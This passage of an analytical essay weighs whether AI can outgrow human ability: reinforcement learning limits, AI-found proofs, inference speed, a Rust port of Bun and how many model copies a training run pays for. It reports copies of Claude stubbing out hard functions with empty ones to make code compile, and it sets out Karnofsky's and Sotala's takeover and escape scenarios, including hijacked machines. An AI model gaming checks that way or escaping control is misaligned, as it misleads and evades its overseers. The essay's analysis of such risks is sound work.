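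The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The network always plays against a copy of itself, so the games never become too easy or too hard. Because the cycle uses no human games, human skill does not limit the result. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and it far surpassed Stockfish, then the champion chess program.

A computer can check work in mathematics and programming, although there is no opponent to play against. Developers start with a pretrained language model and have it write several solutions to each problem. A checking program scores each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and developers use these scores to train the model with reinforcement learning.

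When a checker grades a model's answers during training, nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. If the checker compares final answers, somebody still has to know the right answer. But a checker can also run a program through a set of tests, or verify every step of a formal proof, as the proof-checking software Lean does. Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that nobody had proved before, so this kind of training can continue beyond what humans already know.

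David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly by learning from their own experience. An agent that gives advice about sleep, for example, could learn from how well people sleep after following it. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's earlier "bitter lesson", that the biggest advances in AI have come from machines that learn with a lot of computation and little built-in human knowledge.

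Learning from experience would also solve the shortage of text, because an agent can always generate more data by making another attempt. Genewein and colleagues think training on such self-generated data may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company on the idea, with reported initial funding of about a billion dollars, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). The funding shows that investors believe him, but not that learning from experience works as well outside games and mathematics.

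### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that current reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave each model *k* attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

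The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its counterpart with reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. On a harder competition test, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. They conclude that the training makes a model choose its good approaches more often and lose some of its rarer ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend what the model could solve, but it requires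 that a stronger model already exist.

They used fairly small models and left open whether much longer training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when models are trained with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a model can improve greatly by choosing good approaches more often. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete it more than a third of the time. Each step was within the base model's range, but only the trained model could produce the proof in practice. A model limited to its base model's range may also exceed people, if that range includes things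 no person has done.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different worry, about efficiency, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a model can learn about three bits of information from each token during most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, it can learn at most one bit from a whole attempt, which can take over 10,000 tokens for a hard reasoning problem and perhaps a million for a long software task. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

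An attempt yields at most one bit on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1%. A model therefore learns least from the problems furthest beyond its present ability, which matter most for getting past human level.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He also notes that a checker can give partial credit, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board often isn't.

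He writes that in narrow tasks, reinforcement learning goes through the human range "without even a kink in the learning curve", but he thinks it lacks breadth. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari video game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Pretraining on human text gives models breadth, but he expects progress from it to at least slow at the top of the human range, where no better human techniques are left to copy. He compares this to a poor country that grows fast while it catches up with rich ones and more slowly afterwards.

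### Proofs that no person had found

In November 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems for which no human proof existed, so they had no proof to copy. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If a grid has *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The two also differ only in the minus signs in larger grids. These signs make shortcuts possible, so the work needed to calculate the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

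The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives the details in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that, for some positive constant *c*, the permanent takes at least exp(*c* log^(4/3) *n*) additions and multiplications when *n* is large. OpenAI's proof gives the same kind of bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), so both bounds eventually outgrow every fixed power.

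A day later, OpenAI released a proof about how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts the history. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October, an OpenAI system found a method with an exponent of 9/4, and the November proof shows that no method can do better. With this method, doubling the size of the matrices increases the work about 4.8-fold, compared with eightfold for the schoolbook method.

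Human researchers soon found their own proofs that 9/4 is achievable, and computer scientist Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) explains the result with an explicit algorithm. The proof that nothing lower is possible was more surprising. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work must exceed *n*² by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected any bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

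Someone who thinks human data holds AI near human level could argue, with some justification, that these systems only rearranged human ideas, though very thoroughly. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", and the 9/4 method builds on a theory of Strassen's. But the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur judged that the VP ≠ VNP work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

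In October, OpenAI produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", as her husband Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A majority vote among human mathematicians would be unlikely to produce an idea that none of them had considered.

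Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so a result that combines old ideas still counts as going beyond what people could do if they had tried for decades to get it and failed. We can't tell from the proofs alone how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each problem contributed, but in any case learning from human data has not held AI at human level in mathematics. If pretraining contributed most, predicting human text was enough to get past what human mathematicians had achieved. If reinforcement learning did, the limits that Yue and colleagues found in small models in 2025 don't hold for the strongest models of 2026.

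### Fields without a quick check

Mathematics is close to ideal for learning from outcomes. Lean can check a formal proof with little compute and as often as needed, and confident writing doesn't affect the result. It can also check proofs too long for any person to check by hand. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

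Most of the other recent successes that Genewein and colleagues list also come from work that a computer can check. AI has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, found and patched nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and improved the design of computer chips. The list also includes proposals to use existing drugs against other diseases, but somebody has to test each of these in a laboratory and eventually in patients.

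Feedback can be slow. If a treatment takes five years to show an effect, the result of each attempt arrives five years later, and more computing power doesn't shorten the wait. Running many attempts in parallel helps when they are similar and easy to make, as with advice to millions of patients. It doesn't help with a war or a pension reform, where there may be only one attempt and nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise.

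Feedback can also be unclear. No program can check whether an essay is wise or a manager's decision was fair, so developers rely on ratings from people or other models. A model trained on ratings learns to produce what the raters like, even when they are mistaken. Human ability therefore limits the model again, but the limit is higher than with imitation because people can often recognise a better plan than they could have devised. Their judgments become less reliable the further the work exceeds their own ability.

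Skill in mathematics might carry over to such fields. A model that has learned to detect its own errors and abandon a bad approach could do the same in medicine or law. Ord's examples are a reason not to assume this, since DeepMind's superhuman Go program couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. But language models start with far more breadth than a Go program, and the 2026 proofs required them to combine ideas from several parts of mathematics. Nobody has yet shown a comparable jump past the best people in a field where feedback is slow or unclear. Such a jump would be hard to demonstrate, because poor feedback also makes it hard to tell who is best.

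Human experts in these fields have the same problem, and many of them aren't very good. Long-range political forecasters did no better than newspaper readers. An AI could match such experts by reading what they wrote, and do a little better by averaging out their errors. After that, it would improve only as fast as it could gather results of its own. Gathering results takes minutes in some kinds of work and decades in others. AI research is somewhere in between, since many of its experiments give a clear score within hours or weeks. The data-ceiling argument is therefore a reason to expect slower progress past the best people in politics or medicine, but not a reason to expect AI to stop there.

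## How much faster than a brain a human-level system could run

An AI system could think faster than a person even if it never learned to think better. Many estimates of how much faster start by comparing hardware. Bostrom, quoted in *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a modern microprocessor, which runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), a ratio of ten million. Signals also travel faster in electronics. Nerve fibres carry them at up to about 120 metres a second, while electronic pulses travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light (*Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication*), or about 1.7 million times as fast.

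Brains and computers need different numbers of steps per thought, so neither number is a ratio of thinking speeds. The brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. In that time a neuron can fire at most 20 times, so the brain must recognise the image in roughly 20 consecutive steps, with an enormous number of neurons working in parallel at each step. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it writes. If it has a trillion weights, a 2 GHz processor that did one operation per cycle would take about 17 minutes to write one token. Models write quickly because their chips do many thousands of operations at once.

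The difference in signal speed matters mainly because a computer could be far larger than a brain without longer delays between its parts. A fast nerve signal crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in a little over a thousandth of a second, and an electronic pulse travels about 250 kilometres in the same time.

Hardware speed is a poor guide to thinking speed even within a single brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, while a person's behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex also transmits about 10 bits a second.

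### Tokens per second and words per minute

Zheng and Meister get their figure of 10 bits a second by estimating how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit of information, because the preceding text makes it easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The fingers don't seem to limit the typist's speed. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds and take in 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. A lecturer speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces 13 bits a second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second.

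*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates count only the choices that affect the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, they count which key a person hits but not how hard. The rates therefore measure what a person gets done rather than everything the brain does, which suits a comparison with a machine.

Today's leading models write at around 50 to 60 tokens a second in ordinary service. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 62.2 for that model, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Special hardware is much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. The fastest rate in Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, is 3,431 tokens a second, for the small open model Gemma 4 31B on chips from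 Groq. A token of English averages about three-quarters of a word, which gives these comparisons:

| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of a fast typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 2,800 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 280 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips | up to 3,431 | 154,000 | 1,290 |

The typist's 10 bits a second is also Zheng and Meister's figure for human behaviour in general, so the last column compares each model with both. On the same scale, GPT-5.6 Sol produces about 2,800 bits a second, or 2.8 kilobits. Zheng and Meister imagined rebuilding the roads one day for machines that think at "kilobits/s".

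These multiples could be too low, because the typist is copying a manuscript, and people write much more slowly when they have to decide what to say. They could also be too high, because models write a lot of step-by-step reasoning before they answer. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes an average of 37 minutes per task, while K2 Horizon 375B, a much weaker model, takes about 4 minutes.

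A better comparison would time people and models on the same jobs. Cerebras, the chip company whose hardware runs the Ultrafast service, has published one timing for a model. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the model answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or an average of one every 16 seconds. If it took the questions one at a time, it answered each in about the time an expert would need to read a 90-word paragraph.

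A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that a leading model produces text about 20 times as fast as a person in ordinary service, and a few hundred times as fast on the best hardware. Both figures are far below ten million times. A system that matched people at everything might need to be larger and slower than present models, but even at a tenth of Fable 5.1's speed, it would write 280 words a minute, faster than anyone lectures.

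### What limits the speed of writing

A language model has to write its tokens (words or parts of words) in order, because each one depends on those before it. For each token, the chips must fetch from memory all the weights the model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token and stores each in one byte. A chip that reads 8 trillion bytes a second needs 12.5 milliseconds to fetch them all, so it can't write more than 80 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is.

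Er identifies this memory traffic as the bottleneck on ordinary AI chips. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, and spreads a large model over several wafers so that the weights stay on the chips. Engineers can also partly avoid generating one token at a time. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together in about the time it takes to write one. Models also read faster than they write, because all the tokens of a document are available from the start and can be processed in parallel.

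Companies that run AI models have to trade speed for each user against total output. Once a chip has fetched one of a model's weights, it can use that weight for a hundred users' tokens almost as easily as for one user's, so companies group requests together. Larger groups increase each chip's output, but beyond some point they make every user wait longer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a fast mode runs that model up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. If the prices reflect costs, the same budget produces half as many tokens in fast mode. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between running a few fast copies of a model and many slower ones.

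### What an unchanged mind gains from speed

Suppose engineers had a system with exactly the abilities of one competent professional and could run it day and night at 10, 100 or 1,000 times human speed. A person works about 2,000 hours a year.

| Speed | Time for one working year | Time for a 40-year career | Thinking time during a one-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8 days | 11 months | 10 hours |
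| 100 times | 20 hours | 33 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 times | 2 hours | 3 days | 6 weeks |

At 10 times human speed, the system would be like a very quick colleague. At 1,000 times, someone could give it a problem on Friday evening and get back thirty years' work on Monday. It could read everything published on the problem, try hundreds of approaches, check each step several times and start again if the result was poor.

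A sped-up human-level system would still have the mind of one competent professional. Vinge's sped-up dog is the extreme case, since it gains only time and never has a human insight. Whether extra time helps with a problem depends roughly on how likely the mind is to find what it needs on any one day. If the chance is one in a thousand, the search takes almost three years on average at human speed and about a day at 1,000 times that speed. If the chance is zero because the mind can't form the necessary idea, more speed won't help.

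Extra thinking time also helps little with problems that grow exponentially. A chess player has about thirty moves available in a typical position. Without shortcuts, looking one move further ahead means examining thirty times as many positions, so a player who thinks a thousand times faster sees only two moves further. Strong players gain much more from knowing which moves to ignore, and that skill depends on the quality of their thinking rather than its speed.

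A sped-up human mind could do more than a sped-up dog, because people can write down what they have learned, notice mistakes in last year's notes and invent better methods. Three centuries of science came from brains that hardly changed in that time. A fast human-level system that kept good notes could accumulate knowledge in the same way. It probably wouldn't get as far as three centuries of scientists, because they had different ideas and corrected one another's mistakes, while a single mind may keep returning to the same bad idea. The scientists also ran experiments, which take just as long however fast the experimenter thinks.

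### Waiting for the world

The main objection to estimates of fast progress is that the rest of the world doesn't speed up. Cells still divide, concrete still sets, and committees still meet at their usual rates. If a fraction *w* of a project's time is spent waiting and the rest is spent thinking, making the thinking *s* times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

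If a 100-day project includes 30 days of waiting, thinking 10 times faster shrinks the other 70 days to 7, so the project takes 37 days, a speed-up of 2.7 times. With thinking 100 times faster it takes 30.7 days, and at 1,000 times just over 30. Even infinitely fast thinking would speed the project up only 3.3 times. The first tenfold increase saves 63 days, and a further hundredfold increase saves only about 7 more.

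The same limit appears in work done entirely on computers. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks such as preparing reports, Er found that Ultrafast finished the work 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although it can write up to 14 times as fast. If the writing did speed up by the full 14 times, the formula implies that it had taken about 88% of the original time. The other 12%, presumably spent on things like running programs and opening files, took as long as before. Even instant writing would then make the model less than nine times as fast on these tasks.

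A fast thinker can reduce the waiting too. It can design one experiment that answers three questions, run ten experiments side by side, or replace some of them with simulations. If it halved the waiting in the 100-day project, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 6.7. The possible reduction depends on the field and is small for slow medical trials.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the objection to the whole economy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In their account, a new method changes little by itself, because companies have to build products with it, and then people and organisations have to adopt the products and rearrange their work around them, which happens at human speed. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings around the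 new motors. Genewein and colleagues take this seriously as one possible future, in which AI matters about as much as the internet or the smartphone and society has time to adapt.

Narayanan goes further in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argues that the outside world also limits how fast AI itself can improve. A travel-booking agent or a self-driving car must encounter rare problems to learn how to handle them, and that happens only in real use. This takes time, and few people want to be the test subjects. Learning is even slower where mistakes are expensive. Narayanan thinks this explains why AI research tools, which produce a document the user can check, worked better than AI shopping agents, which spend money.

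He also expects that as AI takes over parts of a job, people will concentrate on the rest, and the job will become whatever AI can't yet do. Running a company means doing better than other companies, so an AI that is good at it gives a company no advantage once every competitor uses the same one. He expects enormous changes, but over decades.

Cotra raised two difficulties for Narayanan's view. The first is that skills a system learned in games, programming and simulations, where practice is easy to get, might transfer to work where practice is hard to get. Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against his view, and said the best evidence of it would be a real-world skill that developers had built mostly in a laboratory. The second is that AI will not have changed everything until even the most cautious hospital or court adopts it, but the first large effects need only one place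 that adopts it quickly. Cotra thought the most likely place was inside the AI companies, which could use AI mainly to develop better AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and most large firms. Their argument gives less reason to expect AI to stop at human level, because slow adoption doesn't prevent a developer from building and running a faster or more able system. Slow adoption would stop AI there only if systems couldn't improve without wide use, and in mathematics AI has already improved past the best people without it.

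### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some projects involve almost no waiting for the outside world. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from a language called Zig into Rust, which can rule out in advance the kind of memory errors he was tired of fixing. He estimated that translating it by hand would take three engineers about a year, and he would never have done it that way. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

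He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. Then he set up loops in which one copy of Claude did a piece of work, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once. They translated every file, fixed about 16,000 errors the Rust compiler had found, and worked through Bun's failing tests until they all passed. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at the model's usual prices.

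Most of the reduction in elapsed time came from running many copies at once. Together, the copies wrote 690 million tokens. Er's comparison of Ultrafast with Fable 5 implies that Fable 5 writes about 68 tokens a second, so a single copy would have needed almost four months. Compared with three engineers working for a year, one copy is about nine times as fast as one engineer, a much smaller advantage than it has over a typist.

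Writing the code was also the quick part. Sumner's log shows almost 800,000 new lines on the first day of work, none of which ran yet. The remaining ten days were spent mainly on making the program compile and pass its tests. Some tests take more than a minute each, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and one slow search command could freeze it for minutes. Amdahl's law applies here too, but the waits were minutes instead of years, and a faster machine would shorten most of them.

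Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model, so the estimate of a year for three engineers comes from an interested party. The result is easier to check. The programmer Simon Willison searched the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). The port introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has fixed, and removed 128 old ones.

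The port is a good reply to the claim that fast thinking never leads to fast results, but a weaker one to Narayanan, whose argument allows for quick progress where practice is easy and errors do little harm. The new program had to do what the old one did, and a test suite with more than a million checks could show within hours whether it did. A team building something new has to find out what its users want, which means waiting for people to respond.

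### Reviewing at human pace

As a system works faster, a person can check a smaller share of its work. In the Bun port, the copies added just over a million lines in 11 days. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each line would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. At their peak, the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute, enough to occupy more than a hundred such reviewers.

Sumner relied on the tests and on the copies of Claude that reviewed one another's work. He read only samples of the old and new code, side by side, and watched the process for signs of trouble. When something went wrong, he corrected the instructions instead of the code. He did this after some copies, about two minutes into the first full run, used commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work. He did it again later, when he asked for code that would compile and some copies replaced the difficult functions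 with empty ones.

Both mistakes were visible and easy to reverse. Speed is more dangerous when a mistake is hard to notice and hard to reverse. At 1,000 times human speed, a system does almost a year of continuous thinking while its supervisor sleeps for eight hours. If a board takes a week to decide whether to shut it down, the system has another nineteen years to think. Zheng and Meister suggest that people will have to keep out of places built for such machines, just as snails should avoid highways, but that doesn't help someone whose job is to supervise the machines.

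Developers could run the system slowly. Anthropic would have to slow Fable 5.1 about 17-fold to match the speed of a lecturer, which is technically easy. A person could then watch what one copy was doing in real time. But 64 slow copies would still produce as much as 64 people, and watching each step doesn't help a reviewer who can't understand it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who favour limits on an AI's hardware, point out that a system restricted to human speed could still think much better than people do.

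Running AI slowly also loses money and sometimes makes systems less safe. OpenAI and Anthropic charge more for extra speed. About a decade ago, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which automated programs attacked and defended computer systems, and Narayanan notes that the defences had to respond in seconds instead of days. A defender whose AI ran at human speed would lose to an attacker with faster AI.

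One compromise is to let the system work fast but require a person's approval before any step that is hard to undo. Sumner did something like this by deciding himself when to merge the new code into the main version of Bun and holding back the official release until after further security reviews. For this to work, people have to know in advance which steps are hard to undo, and they have to be able to judge the result without following how the system reached it. Bun had a million automatic checks for judging the result, but very little other work has anything similar.

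## The limits of brains that software does not share

Jarred Sumner finished the Bun port in 11 days mostly because he could run 64 copies of one model at once, each as skilled as the others from the start. Nobody can copy an engineer this way. Human brains have biological limits, and most of these wouldn't apply to a human-level AI even if it thought no better or faster than a person.

### What holds a brain back

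The last column of this table draws on Genewein and colleagues' list of digital advantages and on Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), a survey of what a mind might gain from running on a computer.

| Limit of the brain | Why brains have it | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A newborn's head has to fit through the birth canal | Spread over as many chips as its owner can pay for |
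| Power of about 20 watts | Our ancestors had to find the food for it | Draw megawatts from the grid |
| Working memory of about four items | Unclear, but items held in mind together seem to interfere with one another | Keep the text of several books available |
| Decades of growing up and schooling | Each brain has to form its own connections through practice | Start work as soon as someone has copied the files |
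| No direct transfer of skill | No two brains have the same wiring, and nothing can read it out | Share weights and records of experience |
| Death | Natural selection rewards having descendants more than lasting for ever | Restart from a backup or move to a new computer |
| No access to its own design | Survival never required a brain to inspect its own wiring | Edit its code and test the changes on copies |

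Food probably limited the size of the human brain at least as much as the birth canal did. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The birth canal is less of a limit than people often suppose, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size and most of its growth happens after birth. Sotala cites studies that found a correlation between brain size and intelligence in rats, in people and across species, and suggests that more parallel hardware could make a mind more intelligent in general. Among people the correlation is modest, so doubling an AI's hardware might not make it much more intelligent.

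A language model's working memory is the text it is currently processing, and Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books in seconds. But they concede that models still have trouble with tasks involving very long texts, so a model that has taken in a book may not use all of it well.

According to Sotala, a person needs two or even three decades before doing productive work, and raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. When that person retires or dies, most of the skill is lost and someone else has to learn it again. A developer has to train a model only once, because every copy has the skill.

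Copies could also learn from one another's work. If they are identical, they can pool the changes to their weights that each one would make from its own experience. Current systems don't do much of this, since developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. A copy that spends a month getting to know a company keeps only what it has written down. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else act isn't always enough to learn how to decide. For example, a record of a doctor's prescriptions can mislead a learner if it leaves out what the doctor saw in the patient.

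Sotala's claim about access to one's own design has also come only partly true. He expected that people could build an AI to be easy to understand and modify. Anyone with a neural network's weights can read and change them all, but nobody knows what most of them do. He also described a cruder method that no one can use on people, which is to make thousands of copies, change each one slightly, test them all for a long time and delete the ones that got worse.

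Better methods of thinking can improve performance more than better hardware. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

He also lists human weaknesses that software might avoid, such as boredom, fatigue and a tendency to believe whatever is socially useful. An operator could save a copy of a digital mind when it was rested and motivated, and restore that copy whenever the current one began to tire. His hope that an AI might never acquire human biases seems less realistic now that developers train AI on human writing, which is full of them.

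### How many workers one training run pays for

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer who has just finished training has enough computers to run a great many copies. A rough estimate of how many requires only the number of weights in the model, *N*, and the number of tokens of text it trains on, *D*.

1. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2*N* operations.
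2. In training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about 4*N* more operations per token. Training therefore takes about 6*ND* operations in total.
3. Spent on running the finished model, the same computation would produce 6*ND*/2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same computers can then use it to produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day, whatever the model's size. A worker who produced 10 tokens a second for eight hours would produce 288,000 a day, so the computers could do the work of about 1.56 million such workers. Ten tokens a second is 450 words a minute, almost four times the speed of a fast typist, so this rate allows for reasoning that never appears in the finished work.

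This estimate assumes that chips are as efficient at writing as in training, but memory traffic slows writing down. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their arithmetic speed. If chips do a quarter as much useful arithmetic when writing as in training, the workforce shrinks to about 390,000. It shrinks further if the copies spend much of their time rereading long files.

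Other corrections make the workforce larger. The formula covers only pretraining, and Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. If the later stages use the same amount and all the training still has to fit in the same 100 days, the developer needs twice as many computers and can later run twice as many copies on them.

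The number of copies also grows after training ends. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If one developer's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold each year, 390,000 workers would become 1.8 million after a year and more than 8 million after two, without any improvement in the model. One year's growth is a weak basis for a forecast, though, and a developer may prefer to use the new computers to train a better model.

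### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI with merely human abilities could overpower humanity if its copies worked together. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and over a thousand times the staff of Google.

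Most of the difference between Karnofsky's figure and 1.56 million comes from how much computing he expects training to take relative to running the model. At 10 tokens a second, his copies would write 10^17 tokens. By the 3*D* rule, the model would have to be trained on the equivalent of 33 quadrillion tokens, about 2,200 times as many as in the calculation above. His figures come from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, and he chose values consistent with an early arrival, around 2036. If developers can reach human level with much less training, there will be far fewer copies of the first system at the start.

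Counting chips instead of training runs gives numbers closer to Karnofsky's. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run enough copies of the best current models around the clock to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, could match the hours of 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

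These figures cover the whole industry, and they count hours of work without measuring its quality. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the resources a single developer uses to train the kind of AI he has in mind could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much in a day as ten million people working nonstop.

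Whether anyone would run so many copies depends on demand. Li and Bye think there may not be enough work for them. If a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, but at recent growth rates the leading developers' annual revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) instead sees a risk that computing power will run short, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage would raise the price of running copies, but it would also mean that people had found work for them.

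In Karnofsky's account, the first several hundred million copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. People could try to switch the computers off, but he argues that a population that large could probably recruit human allies and get hold of computers that nobody else controlled.

He also doubts that running only a few copies would be safe, since one that escaped could multiply on other people's computers. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself on hacked home computers. He assumed that it needed only 10^13 operations a second, that it could hijack about 350,000 machines, as many as the largest criminal networks had, and that future machines would be a hundred times as powerful. The best current models need much more memory than a home computer has, so an escaped copy would have to get into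 data centres, which are fewer and probably better guarded.

Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies being more capable than the median person, because several hundred million people of median ability wouldn't obviously overpower the other 5 billion of working age. He compares the copies to unusually well-paid scientists, software engineers and traders. The copies would also have to act together, which he assumes without arguing for it. But even if neither condition holds, his calculation shows that the amount of work an AI does can keep growing while the quality of that work stays at human level.

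### Is a million copies worth a million people?

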